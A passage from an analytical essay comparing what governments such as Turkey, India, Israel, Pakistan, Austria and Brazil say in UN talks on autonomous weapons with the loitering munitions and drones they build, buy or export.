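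Azerbaijani soldiers were using the Kargu in exercises by 2024. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reports a later sale of the Kargu and the Alpagu to an unnamed European NATO member, which will mount both on armored vehicles. The Alpagu is a smaller, fixed-wing munition that STM expected to enter Turkish service by the end of 2021, according to Defence Turkey's *STM General Manager Özgür GÜLERYÜZ* (2021). STM hopes the European sale will lead to others. Four days after Turkey's statement in Geneva, Savunma Günlüğü's *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026) announced that the company would exhibit that month in Poland, South Africa and Azerbaijan.

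Turkey's weapons program is consistent with its diplomatic position. It opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons and claims the right to develop and sell them, which it does. No one has proven that Turkish forces have ever let a Kargu drone select its own target.

### India's plea against stigma

India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while Turkey and Israel abstained. In 2024 all three abstained. India has objected mainly to the forum. The resolutions started work on the subject in New York, where a majority can pass a decision, but India wants it to stay in the CCW, where India can block one. In September 2026 its ambassador again warned the preparatory committee against "parallel mandates" and a "parallel set of rules", according to the United Nations transcript.

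The ambassador called the elements a strong and balanced foundation and wanted the Review Conference to endorse them. India then asked for a mandate that would give the Group enough time to continue its deliberations, which Austria had said would settle nothing. It also proposed that states use the meetings to compare how they apply the elements and the 2019 principles at home. The ambassador said that any future framework should not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use", and that governments should avoid stigmatizing the technology.

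The first half of that request is familiar, since the 2019 principles already protect civilian uses and hardly any delegation would argue for impeding legitimate research. The plea against stigma reveals more about India's own interests. The campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions hoped to use stigma to influence countries that refused to sign the treaties, by making the weapons embarrassing to use and harder to sell. India joined neither treaty, and it evidently expects that a condemnation of autonomous weapons could hurt it without its consent. This suggests that India has an interest in the weapons, because a government without one would have little reason to worry.

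India's purchases explain the worry. The army flew a swarm of 75 drones at its annual parade in January 2021 and began taking delivery of swarm drones from an Indian start-up in 2023. It also ordered 480 Nagastra-1 loitering munitions from an Indian manufacturer, which delivered the first 120 in June 2024. The Nagastra-1 has a range of about 15 kilometers when an operator steers it and about 30 in what the reports call autonomous mode. That probably means it flies to coordinates chosen before launch, which would keep it outside the category of weapons under discussion in Geneva. A swarm can also fall outside that category, because drones can keep formation and avoid collisions without selecting targets.

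India now sells such weapons too. *India's IG Defence tests KAL loitering munition, confirms Oman export* (Singsit, 2026) describes flight tests of a strike drone with a range of up to 1,000 kilometers. IG Defence is a private company, so the Oman export is evidence of an industry with foreign customers rather than of a state purchase. The drone's range shows little about its autonomy, because although an ordinary radio link would not reach that far, a drone can fly to preset coordinates without one.

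India budgets little for what it labels military AI. In 2019 the defense ministry set aside one billion rupees a year for AI projects, then about $14 million. Georgetown's researchers estimated that China's military was spending over a hundred times as much in 2020. The Indian figure leaves out AI built into weapons, so it would miss most of the spending relevant to autonomous weapons. Still, the gap suggests that India's interest in "research" is at least partly about catching up, and a country that expects to be behind when a ban takes effect has a particular reason to fear one.

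India's statements therefore fit its program. It has openly asked for more discussion and for freedom to develop the technology in the meantime.

### Israel, the Harpy and the Harop

Israel prefers existing humanitarian law to new rules. Its delegates have argued since the early years of the talks that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian as well as military advantages. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted against the 2025 resolution, as did the United States. In September 2026 it was the last state on the list to speak on the subject in the preparatory committee. Apart from congratulations, its delegate said only that the CCW was the right forum, that the report did not prejudge the nature of the elements, and that Israel would continue the discussion.

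Of the three countries, Israel says the least in the talks and has been building autonomous weapons the longest. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s, decades before most governments had a position on such weapons. Its crew loads the types of radar signal to look for, chooses an area and launches the munition from a truck. The Harpy circles until it picks up a matching signal, then dives at the source. The crew does not have to know beforehand which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one.

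The Harpy clearly belongs in the Geneva category as the chair reads it, and it also meets the definitions used by the Pentagon and the House of Lords committee. Anyone who claims that autonomous weapons do not exist yet must be using a much narrower definition.

The Harop, which Israel introduced in the 2000s, has a camera and a data link. An operator watches the video, picks a target and can call off the dive. According to some descriptions, it can also home in on radars without an operator, as the Harpy does. If it lacks that mode, the Harop is a remotely operated weapon, even though it is newer and more sophisticated than the Harpy. Israel added an operator mainly so that the weapon could attack targets that do not transmit, such as a truck or a switched-off radar.

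The table sorts the main weapons in these three programs by who selects the target.

| Weapon | What it attacks | Who selects the target | Within the Geneva characterization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars that are transmitting | The munition | Yes |
| Harop | Anything its camera can see | The operator | Only if it can also attack radars by itself |
| Kargu-2 | Vehicles and people | The operator, according to STM | Yes, if it already has the capability Demir described |
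| Nagastra-1 | Fixed points or what its operator sees | The operator | Probably not |

Israel has exported both munitions widely. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought the Harpy. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016, when one hit a bus and killed several volunteers, and used it on a larger scale in 2020. India also owns Harops, and Pakistan said in May 2025 that it had shot down 25 of them.

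The UN Panel's Libya report also lists a Harpy among the weapons delivered to the government side. It dates the finding to 6 April 2020, more than seven weeks before its entry for the Kargu-2, and does not name the country responsible. The Harpy is designed to attack radars, and Haftar's forces had air defense systems that used them. If anyone launched it, a weapon designed to need no operator was used in the same campaign as the Kargu-2. Reporters looking for the first killer robot missed this, and may have been less troubled by a machine that attacks radars than by one that chases soldiers.

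The United States is the only outside government known to have restrained these exports, and it did not use a UN text to do so. After China sent some of its Harpys back to Israel for work in 2004, the United States objected to what it saw as an upgrade and suspended cooperation on several military projects. Under this pressure from its most important ally, Israel agreed in 2005 to consult Washington about sensitive sales, and it later tightened its export law. Washington was worried about China's strength and did not object to the Harpy's autonomy.

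### Targeting software in Gaza

Much of the recent argument about Israel and military AI concerns software. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target.

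Lavender only recommends targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon even if the magazine's account is entirely correct. ThePrint blurred this distinction when it counted Gaza among the wars with "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons". A treaty that followed the Geneva characterization would cover the Harpy but not Lavender, although Lavender has been linked to far more deaths. Critics of Israel's conduct in Gaza would therefore gain little from such a treaty, and the munitions Israel builds and sells better explain its opposition to one than Lavender does.

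Israel's statements are consistent with its program, but they don't reveal how its forces set and use autonomous weapons. In Trager's model, a determined state may stay silent to avoid alerting its rivals. Because Israel exports the Harpy, it has little left to hide about owning such weapons, but it has more to hide about how it uses them.

### Whether a reservation reveals more than a pledge

A delegation's request to protect its source code can be better evidence of a national autonomous weapons industry than a promise of human control, because nearly every delegation makes that promise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 governments have an industry that builds weapons with some autonomy, and that 90 percent of governments endorse human control, both among those with the industry and among those without it. An endorsement then leaves the chance that a government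 has the industry at 20 percent. If 30 percent of governments with the industry would formally ask for protection, but only 3 percent of the others would, then 60 governments with the industry and 24 without it would ask. A request would therefore raise the chance to 71 percent.

Turkey's industry is already on view at arms fairs, so its reservation is useful mainly as a guide to the negotiations in 2027 and 2028. Other governments can expect Turkey to resist software inspections, limits on development and any rule that a person must supervise the whole attack, and India to resist language that condemns the weapons as a class. They can predict very little about Israel beyond its opposition to a treaty.

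Turkey's reservation made it harder for the country to claim credit for restraint later, since any diplomat can now quote it back. Turkey faced no visible penalty for the statement, and government lawyers add such clauses by habit, but it would have been easier to join the consensus and say nothing.

Turkey's reservation is more informative than a general pledge because it is specific, but a pledge could be specific too. STM says that an operator fully performs every Kargu strike. If the Turkish government had promised the same for its own forces, other states could have held it to that promise. Instead, it recorded that the elements do not require constant direct control. Either Turkey expects to buy weapons that work differently from the Kargu, or it does not want to be bound by its own manufacturer's description.

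## Pakistan, Austria and Brazil: states that call for a treaty

Pakistan, Austria and Brazil want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and they work to get one. At the March 2026 session in Geneva, they were among the five countries that spoke ten times or more, along with Russia and the United States, by Automated Decision Research's count. But a state may give up as little by calling for a ban as by promising responsible use. Pakistan, which buys and builds armed drones with India in mind, has more to give up than Austria or Brazil.

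### Pakistan's case for a ban

In May 2013, a year before the CCW talks began, the UN Human Rights Council discussed a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" by its expert on extrajudicial killings, Christof Heyns. Heyns wanted a freeze, but Pakistan recommended prohibition, arguing that the weapons might encourage wars and that nobody could restrict them once they existed, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds dialogue* (2013). The United States was then carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan's border regions. Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, said experience with drones had shown that "once such weapons are in use, it is impossible to stop them", quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons*. Human Rights Watch says Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban.

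Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that a state that fights with machines loses few of its own soldiers, so its leaders find it easier to start a war and may be tempted to strike first. The other side can't respond with the same kind of weapons, so it retaliates elsewhere or by other means, and the conflict spreads.

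This argument is plausible, but much of it applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which Pakistan does not propose to ban. Machines may also make a crisis easier to contain, because a government can ignore the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot.

The proposal does not name India. In a 2025 statement about arms talks in general, Pakistan accused India of being emboldened by its "perceived military and technological asymmetry". In September 2025, Defense Minister Khawaja Asif cited the use of autonomous munitions in that year's fighting with India, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*.

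Pakistan's ban would be much broader than China's. It covers development and deployment as well as use, and a single forbidden feature is enough to ban a weapon. One such feature is the lack of "human control over the decision to use force". Weapons that keep this control would still have to be interruptible at every stage, attack only objects that are military by nature, and operate only where no civilians are present. On a plain reading, the ban would cover the Harpy, a weapon that chooses which radar to attack, and would therefore take it away from India, Pakistan's main rival.

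### What Pakistan flies and builds

Pakistan's armed forces announced their first two domestically made drones in November 2013, six months after Aftab's speech. One of them, the Burraq, was firing missiles at militants by September 2015. Pakistan has since bought armed drones from China and Turkey, including the Wing Loong II and the Bayraktar TB2. Under a plan announced in 2018, Pakistan would build 48 Wing Loong IIs with China, and in 2021 Turkish Aerospace agreed to make parts of its Anka drone in Pakistan. Crews fly all of these aircraft remotely, so none counts as an autonomous weapon.

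The evidence on Pakistan's expendable attack drones is weaker. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night in May 2025. Press reports identified some of the wreckage from that conflict as the YIHA-III, a one-way attack drone that Pakistan reportedly developed with Turkish help. Most of this information comes from India, which had reasons to emphasize the scale of the attack and Turkey's part in it. A drone that dives at coordinates chosen before launch does not select a target, and it is hard to tell from the wreckage whether the software could select one.

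The evidence is too limited to show whether Pakistan has autonomous weapons. If it does, it has not broken a promise, because it asked for a treaty and never offered to disarm alone. Pakistan hedged in its 2023 proposal by warning that a failure to agree on rules would oblige states "to defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal".

### Austria's campaign and its small arsenal

Austria has led the effort in New York. Kmentt, the Austrian ambassador who ran much of it, describes it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium* (2026). In 2022, 70 states joined a joint statement. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, its 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations, and its 2025 resolution told the Group of Governmental Experts to finish the elements. Each resolution's demands were modest enough that more than 150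 states voted for it.

Austria was more demanding in Geneva in September 2026. Its delegate asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable" and warned against letting each country interpret the law in its own way, according to the United Nations transcript. Two months later, Austria accepted a mandate that did not contain the word "negotiate". It could have blocked that mandate under the consensus rule, as Russia blocked stronger ones, but that would have left the talks with no mandate, which would have suited Russia better than Austria.

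Austria would give up little under a treaty. The country is neutral, and all its neighbors are friendly. Its best-known military drone, the Schiebel Camcopter S-100, is a small uncrewed helicopter that navies use mainly for surveillance. In 2024 its army ordered 36 Skyranger turrets, vehicle-mounted guns that track and shoot down drones. They are similar to older ship-defense guns, which few people want to ban. Austria's most awkward export is the Rotax engine, made in Upper Austria, which powered the Bayraktar TB2 drone. The factory's Canadian owner suspended some deliveries in 2020 after Azerbaijan used the TB2 against Armenian forces. The TB2 is remotely piloted, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict that trade.

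Austria's record on cluster munitions is better evidence of its sincerity. Its parliament banned them before the 2008 treaty existed, and the army then destroyed its stockpile. The stockpile was small and Austria was unlikely to need it, but the government gave up a weapon it owned before its rivals did the same. A national law against autonomous weapons would bind Austria in the same way, at a time when armies are much keener to buy these weapons than cluster munitions.

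### Brazil's diplomacy and its arms makers

Brazil called for a ban in November 2017 and joined Austria and Chile the next year in formally proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. It has since become the main organizer of joint statements in Geneva, working with Norway and Ireland. In September 2026 its delegate told the preparatory committee that merely continuing the existing mandate was "not an acceptable outcome". The delegate also regretted that the elements do not recognize a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

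Brazil has a much larger arms industry than Austria, but it is not known mainly for autonomous weapons. Its air force flies Israeli-made Hermes drones for surveillance. Its navy has developed an anti-ship missile, the MANSUP, which flies toward a ship's expected position and then finds the ship with its own radar. The crew chooses the target ship, but if several ships are close together, the missile may have to pick one. It is unclear whether this counts as selecting a target, as it is for a drone that loses sight of a marked truck. Many navies have used similar missiles since the 1970s.

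SIATT, the company responsible for the missile's guidance, sold a 50% stake in 2023 to EDGE, an Emirati arms group that makes loitering munitions. Brazil could therefore acquire an interest in such weapons fairly quickly.

Brazil joined the land mine treaty but stayed out of the treaty on cluster munitions, which a Brazilian company had made and exported. Brazil also objected to how states negotiated that treaty, so commerce may not be the whole explanation. Its support for rules on autonomous weapons has not yet put a Brazilian product at risk in the same way. For now, the description "words and program agree" fits both Brazil and Austria, though it is easy for both countries to meet.

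### From 42 states to 76

In Brazil's joint statement of September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them in November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Automated Decision Research counted 26 new supporters in March 2026 and four more in September, for a total of 76.

Those 76 states made different commitments. Brazil's updated statement of September 2026 had 47 backers. Automated Decision Research also counted states through group statements, including those by the African parties to the CCW, and a government can accept a group statement without much thought. Some of the 76 have not said they want a legally binding result. In November, the campaign separately counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument.

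All the declarations referred to drafts from before the final cuts of September 2026. Several supporters, including Norway and Cuba, said afterward that the weakened text was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The cuts therefore do not seem to have broken up the group, although nobody has asked all 76 again.

The majority route under Article 8 would test their commitment more. Once a state proposes a protocol in writing, the Secretary-General writes to every party for its view, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). On paper, the 70 parties in the group are enough. But answering yes would mean openly defying Russia and the United States, which is politically harder than supporting a statement that asks them to join.

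### Which supporters have the weapons

Five of the 44 states behind the November 2025 working paper have no armed forces: Costa Rica, Iceland, Kiribati, Nauru and Panama. Seventeen of the 44 belong to NATO. The campaign says the group includes states that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, but does not say how many.

The natural dataset for a count is the weapons monitor run by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The campaign's *Research and monitoring* describes the monitor as covering both existing systems and those that companies have only announced, if their features might be informative about autonomy. An entry is therefore evidence that someone advertises a weapon, but a contract is needed to show that a government bought it. The monitor also comes from an organization that wants a ban. No outside list can show which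 software an army has switched on.

Contracts and official announcements show that at least three of the 44 states have or have ordered weapons close to the category. Germany has bought the HX-2, France has announced a large order of loitering munitions, and Pakistan has attack drones. Only the HX-2 is clearly advertised as able to attack without a data link. The real number of states with such weapons is probably higher, because Italy, Spain, Sweden and Norway are also in the group and have substantial arms industries.

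A treaty would take no existing weapons from a state without a program, so that state's support is almost no evidence of what it would do if it could build them. The support does tell us something about the diplomacy, because Nauru's answer under Article 8 counts as much as France's. A country that joins a treaty early also gives up weapons it might want later, when they are cheaper and its neighbors have them.

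Singapore raised the main objection to relying on such support. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. The land mine treaty partly answers this objection, since it made the weapon less respectable even among some states that never joined. But that effect took years and has not stopped Russia from laying mines in Ukraine.

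### Arming while asking for a ban

A government can sincerely want a ban and still buy the weapons. Suppose Pakistan and India each choose whether to arm with autonomous weapons. The payoffs in the table are invented. Pakistan's is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | India refrains | India arms |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Pakistan arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If India refrains from arming, Pakistan gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by refraining. If India arms, Pakistan gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining. Pakistan does better by arming either way, and so does India, so both arm and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither armed. In this prisoner's dilemma, it is consistent for a state to arm now and vote later for an enforceable ban.

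The ban has to be enforceable, though. Cheating gains a state 1 point whatever the other state does, so the expected penalty must be at least 1. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the penalty must be at least 5, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the table. Autonomy that depends on software is hard to detect, so this is a serious problem for any treaty.

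The same payoffs also give an insincere state a reason to call for a ban. A government that plans to cheat has even more reason than an honest one to want the other side to refrain. The two should differ in their attitude to inspection, since a cheat would want as little of it as possible. Pakistan calls compliance and verification provisions "key ingredients" of binding rules, whereas Turkey has ruled out any duty to share source code. This is only slight evidence of Pakistan's sincerity, because no inspections are imminent.

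The table also assumes that the two countries are equally strong. If India expects to win an arms race, its payoff when both arm might be 3.5 instead of 1. India would then prefer the race to a ban, while Pakistan would still prefer the ban. That fits what the two governments say in Geneva, but weakness alone can't explain why a state supports a treaty, since India is behind China and still opposes one. A weaker state gains from a ban that makes the stronger state give up weapons, but loses from one that stops it from catching up.

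Pakistan has followed this logic before. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, and it later offered to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did. India refused, and Pakistan built the bomb. Yet since 2009 Pakistan has used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament to block talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Its main objection is that such a treaty would leave India's larger stocks untouched. If the drafters of 2027 and 2028 exempt autonomous weapons already in service, India could keep its Harpys, and Pakistan would have the same reason to object.

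## What the country records show together

No public evidence proves that any of the thirteen governments has broken a commitment on autonomous weapons. Eleven of them have or are buying attack drones or munitions in or near the category under discussion in Geneva. The other two, Austria and Brazil, have few such weapons and are included mainly for comparison. Most of the eleven promised very little, so they had few commitments to break.

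The votes in the table are from December 2025, when the full General Assembly last voted on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the states that opposed the resolution or abstained. The table marks every other state as "for", which could include some of the 16 members, out of 193, that did not vote.

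| State | Declared position | Definition | Vote, 2025 | Strongest documented program | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, no treaty | Broad | Against | Altius munitions, and a directive that permits autonomous weapons | Words and program agree |
| China | Treaty banning use only | Very narrow | Abstained | Harpy and ASN-301 anti-radar munitions | Narrow definition |
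| Russia | No treaty, no moratorium | Narrow | Against | V2U attack drone | Words and program agree |
| Ukraine | Open to a protocol | Geneva text | For | About 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 | Evidence too thin |
| Britain | Open to an instrument of undecided status | Very narrow (2017) | For | Brimstone missile | Narrow definition; too thin for the newer pledge |
| France | Ban some, regulate the rest | Very narrow | For | Planned order of about 2,000 loitering munitions | Narrow definition |
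| Germany | Ban some, regulate the rest | Very narrow | For | HX-2 and Virtus contracts | Narrow definition |
| Turkey | No treaty | Geneva text, as description only | Abstained | Kargu-2 attack drone | Words and program agree |
| India | More deliberation in the CCW | Geneva text | For | Harpy munitions | Words and program agree |
| Israel | Existing law is enough | Geneva text | Against | Harpy munitions | Words and program agree |
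| Pakistan | Treaty banning development and use | Broad | For | Attack drones of unproven autonomy | Evidence too thin |
| Austria | Treaty | Broad | For | Skyranger anti-drone guns | Words and program agree |
| Brazil | Treaty | Broad | For | MANSUP anti-ship missile | Words and program agree |

"Geneva text" means that the government joined the consensus on the 2026 characterization and does not rely on a well-known definition of its own. Russia has its own definition in its working papers, which describe autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance". That wording may exclude any drone that destroys itself in the attack.

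A state's statements and its program agree in seven cases, they differ because of a narrow definition in four, and the evidence is too thin to tell in two. But Russia's agree because it refuses limits and builds the weapons, while Austria's agree because it asks for limits and has almost no program. The table therefore can't show which kinds of statement help an outsider predict a program.

### General pledges of human control

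All thirteen governments endorsed control and human judgment when they joined the consensus on the set of elements in September 2026, so a promise to keep humans in control does not distinguish the builders from the others.

A state's renunciation of "fully autonomous" weapons also doesn't show that it has no autonomous weapons program. Britain, France and Germany have renounced such weapons, and China has proposed a ban on their use, yet all four have programs. Austria and Brazil, which have none, have worked toward a treaty instead, perhaps because they have no program to reassure others about. Two countries without programs are too few to establish that a renunciation is a sign of having one.

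Governments differ once they explain what human control requires. Britain counts testing and training as part of it. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods, and Turkey says that nobody has to supervise the whole attack. Pakistan would require human control over the decision to use force, but only under a treaty that also bound India. None of the eleven builders has committed itself to having a person approve every target, which is the only version of the pledge that would restrict the weapons they are buying.

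### Refusals with a name on them

Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022, at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons that demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. Russia and Israel also voted no, and the resolution passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

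The two positions are compatible, because a government can reserve the launch decision for a person and still want software to sort warning data or route messages. The resolution's demand also applied until the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers dislike being held to. Still, an outsider learns more from the vote than from the promise, because the vote shows roughly what the promise doesn't cover.

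That month's vote on autonomous weapons included states beyond the thirteen countries in the records. Thirteen states opposed the resolution or abstained. By a rough count, at least eight of them make loitering munitions or other one-way attack drones: the United States, Russia, Israel, China, Turkey, Iran, North Korea and Poland. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had written that many of the states withholding support were investing heavily in military AI.

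Suppose that 40 of the 164 states that voted yes also make such weapons, which is a guess and probably too high. Then 48 of the 177 voting states make them, or 27 percent. The estimated chance that a state makes them more than doubles, to 62 percent (8 of 13), if it did not vote yes, but falls only slightly, to 24 percent, if it did.

Some refusals have little to do with weapons. Burundi voted no and Nicaragua abstained, and neither has an arms industry worth protecting. Russia often votes no, but not always. At the same sitting, the Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution urging work on the draft treaty against weapons in space that Russia and China introduced in 2008. Russia will therefore support a binding treaty on some weapons, which makes its rejection of one on autonomous weapons more significant.

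The United States and Israel also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as an attempt to better understand the consequences of military AI. A vote against discussions is hard to explain by any particular weapon, and the US vote probably reflects Washington's attitude to the UN in 2025 more.

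A state can vote for a resolution without changing its position much. India voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons for the first time in 2025, though its position had changed less than the sponsors' text. In explaining its vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. Ten months later, it was asking for more deliberation rather than negotiations.

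### What the September 2026 deletions reveal

States' cuts to the set of elements are weaker evidence than a signed refusal, because the public record does not show which country was behind each one, and a single objection can be enough to remove a phrase.

Suppose that ten well-armed states each have an independent 20 percent chance of objecting to a phrase, and that one objection is enough to remove it. The chance that none of them objects is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the phrase will disappear about 89 percent of the time. An observer who knows only that it disappeared should raise the estimate that any particular state objected from 20 percent to 0.20/0.89, or about 22 percent. Outsiders therefore learn almost as little about one government from an anonymous deletion as from a general pledge, though they learn a good deal about what the whole group can agree on.

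Other statements give some indication of which states sought the deletions. China, Russia, India and Turkey have all sought to protect research or development, so any of them had a motive to remove the references to design and development. The deletion of the reference to ethics points more clearly to Russia, whose delegate argued in 2023, according to the United Nations record, that appeals to humanity and public conscience could not justify a ban.

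Even if outsiders could trace a deletion to one country, it would be poor evidence that the country's weapons lack the quality the deleted words describe. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires explainability. Delegates also sometimes object to wording they could accept, so that they have something to trade later.

Turkey's reservation has none of these problems. The United Nations transcript identifies the speaker, the numbered paragraphs and the meaning Turkey gave them.

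The consensus rule also lets governments that oppose an agreement stay silent while another government blocks it. AP's report on the November conference, in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. A headline for The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. A refusal is informative, but the lack of one from Britain, China or Ukraine reveals little about their positions as long as Russia is taking part in the talks.

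### Whether governments draw definitions around their weapons

Four governments that renounced "fully autonomous" weapons, or offered to ban their use, described them in terms that covered none of the weapons in their own arsenals. The details only partly support the suspicion that officials chose these descriptions to exclude weapons they already had.

Britain's definition requires a machine to understand a commander's intent, which excludes Brimstone and every other weapon anyone has built. A definition written to exempt particular weapons would normally exclude little else. British doctrine was also using nearly the same wording in 2011, two years before the campaign for a ban started, and whoever wrote it was probably thinking about how machines differ from pilots. The ministry's 2024 reply is better evidence of motive, because in it the ministry openly refused a broader definition on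 the grounds that campaigners might base a ban on it.

The United States is the main counterexample. It has the largest budget request for uncrewed systems of the thirteen countries and one of the broadest definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need a senior review, so a broad definition means more reviews but doesn't prohibit any weapons.

These cases suggest that governments define the weapons narrowly when they expect the definition to determine what a ban covers. Russia fits this pattern too, although it has not renounced any weapons. If a treaty adopted Russia's exclusion of ordnance, it might not cover munitions such as the Lancet. But Russia was using that wording before the V2U appeared, so it cannot have written the exclusion for that drone.

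All the governments with narrow definitions accepted a broad characterization in September 2026, when it had no legal force. If the drafters attach prohibitions to it in 2027 or 2028, those governments will have a reason to reopen it.

### Ministries, elections and honest disagreement

A state's diplomatic position could differ from what it builds because the foreign ministry sets the position and the defense ministry buys the weapons. Diplomats may not know what the military is buying, or may know and hope to restrain it. China is the best candidate for this explanation. Its military's dictionary gave a broad description of AI weapons seven years before its diplomats gave their narrow description of autonomous weapons. Elsewhere the ministries seem to have worked together. In France, the defense minister made the pledge and her ministry's ethics committee worked out what it meant. In the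 United States, the State Department's political declaration largely followed the Pentagon's directive.

Changes of government explain few of the changes in position. Four of the thirteen governments changed their position between the Assembly votes of December 2024 and December 2025. The United States went from yes to no, Israel went from abstaining to no, and India and Ukraine stopped abstaining. Of the four, only the United States had a new president or ruling party in between. Outside the thirteen, Argentina voted yes in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly, and abstained in 2025, with Javier Milei as president both times. Milei's closeness to President Trump is a likelier reason for the change than any concern about the weapons themselves.

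Elections have had even less effect on the programs. A Democratic administration wrote the Pentagon's directive in 2012, another revised it and started Replicator in 2023, and a Republican one then asked for far more money. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024 and increased spending on autonomous systems.

Honest disagreement over definitions deserves more weight. "Autonomy" is an ambiguous word, and many engineers would reserve it for a machine that can set its own goals. But if ambiguity were the only cause, some governments should have chosen definitions that covered their own weapons. Britain, France, Germany and China all chose definitions that excluded them. If each government were equally likely to include or exclude its weapons, all four would exclude them by chance one time in sixteen. The actual probability is higher because three of the four are close allies who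 read each other's papers. Even so, lawmakers in London and Paris wrote broader definitions in the same years, which is difficult to explain by the ambiguity of the word.

None of these accounts requires a plan to deceive. Most of the gaps in the table can arise when a defense ministry wants to keep its options open, a foreign ministry wants a statement it can defend, and the wording is vague.

### Bode's argument that practice sets the norm

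Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in work with Hendrik Huelss and others that armed forces also make norms when they design weapons, train crews and fight. What soldiers do routinely comes to seem appropriate, often without any public debate. Comparing what states say with what they build assumes that the rules come from what states say, which Bode disputes.

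Her main evidence comes from air defense systems, which have had automatic modes for decades. Their speed has gradually reduced the operator's job to checking a screen and approving or canceling within seconds. The operator is formally in control but may lack the time or information to question the machine, and military organizations have come to treat this as normal.

Operators can also make mistakes when the system's data is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was diving at them. The crew made the decision in a few minutes and under great stress, and Bode considers this kind of human control too limited to count as control.

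The Geneva record supports her on one important point. Almost no delegation wants to ban ship-defense guns, usually because navies have used them for so long. The phrase "context appropriate" allows whatever level of supervision armies have already adopted. The wording of German coalition agreements loosened in the same way between 2013 and 2025.

Widespread use, however, does not always make a weapon acceptable to states. Armies had used antipersonnel mines for most of a century before 1997, and most states still banned them. It is also hard to tell a new norm from a habit. One sign of a norm would be that other governments stop objecting, and few have publicly criticized Ukraine for letting software guide the last seconds of an attack. But many of them support Ukraine for other reasons, and they might object if Russia's V2U drone did the same over their own territory.

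If Bode is right, the two extra years of drafting favor the states building autonomous weapons. Germany alone plans to buy tens of thousands of loitering munitions, and how its soldiers learn to use them may determine what "human control" means before the drafters agree on a definition.

### Blinding lasers and the Soviet biological program

Of two older promises by states to renounce a weapon that somebody was already developing, one succeeded with little sacrifice and the other failed on an enormous scale.

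In the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyes at long range. The US Army had a rifle-mounted model, the Laser Countermeasure System, and China's Norinco was showing a portable one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. In September 1995 the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Army dropped its rifle-mounted laser around the time states adopted Protocol IV that October.

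States gave up little by banning blinding laser weapons, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The prospect of thousands of blinded veterans also appalled the public. The protocol covers only lasers *designed* to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their range finders and target designators, which can blind people too. The Geneva characterization of autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon can do instead of what it is for, so states cannot protect their useful weapons in the same way.

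The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed biological weapons in laboratories that also did ordinary medical research. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 residents, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

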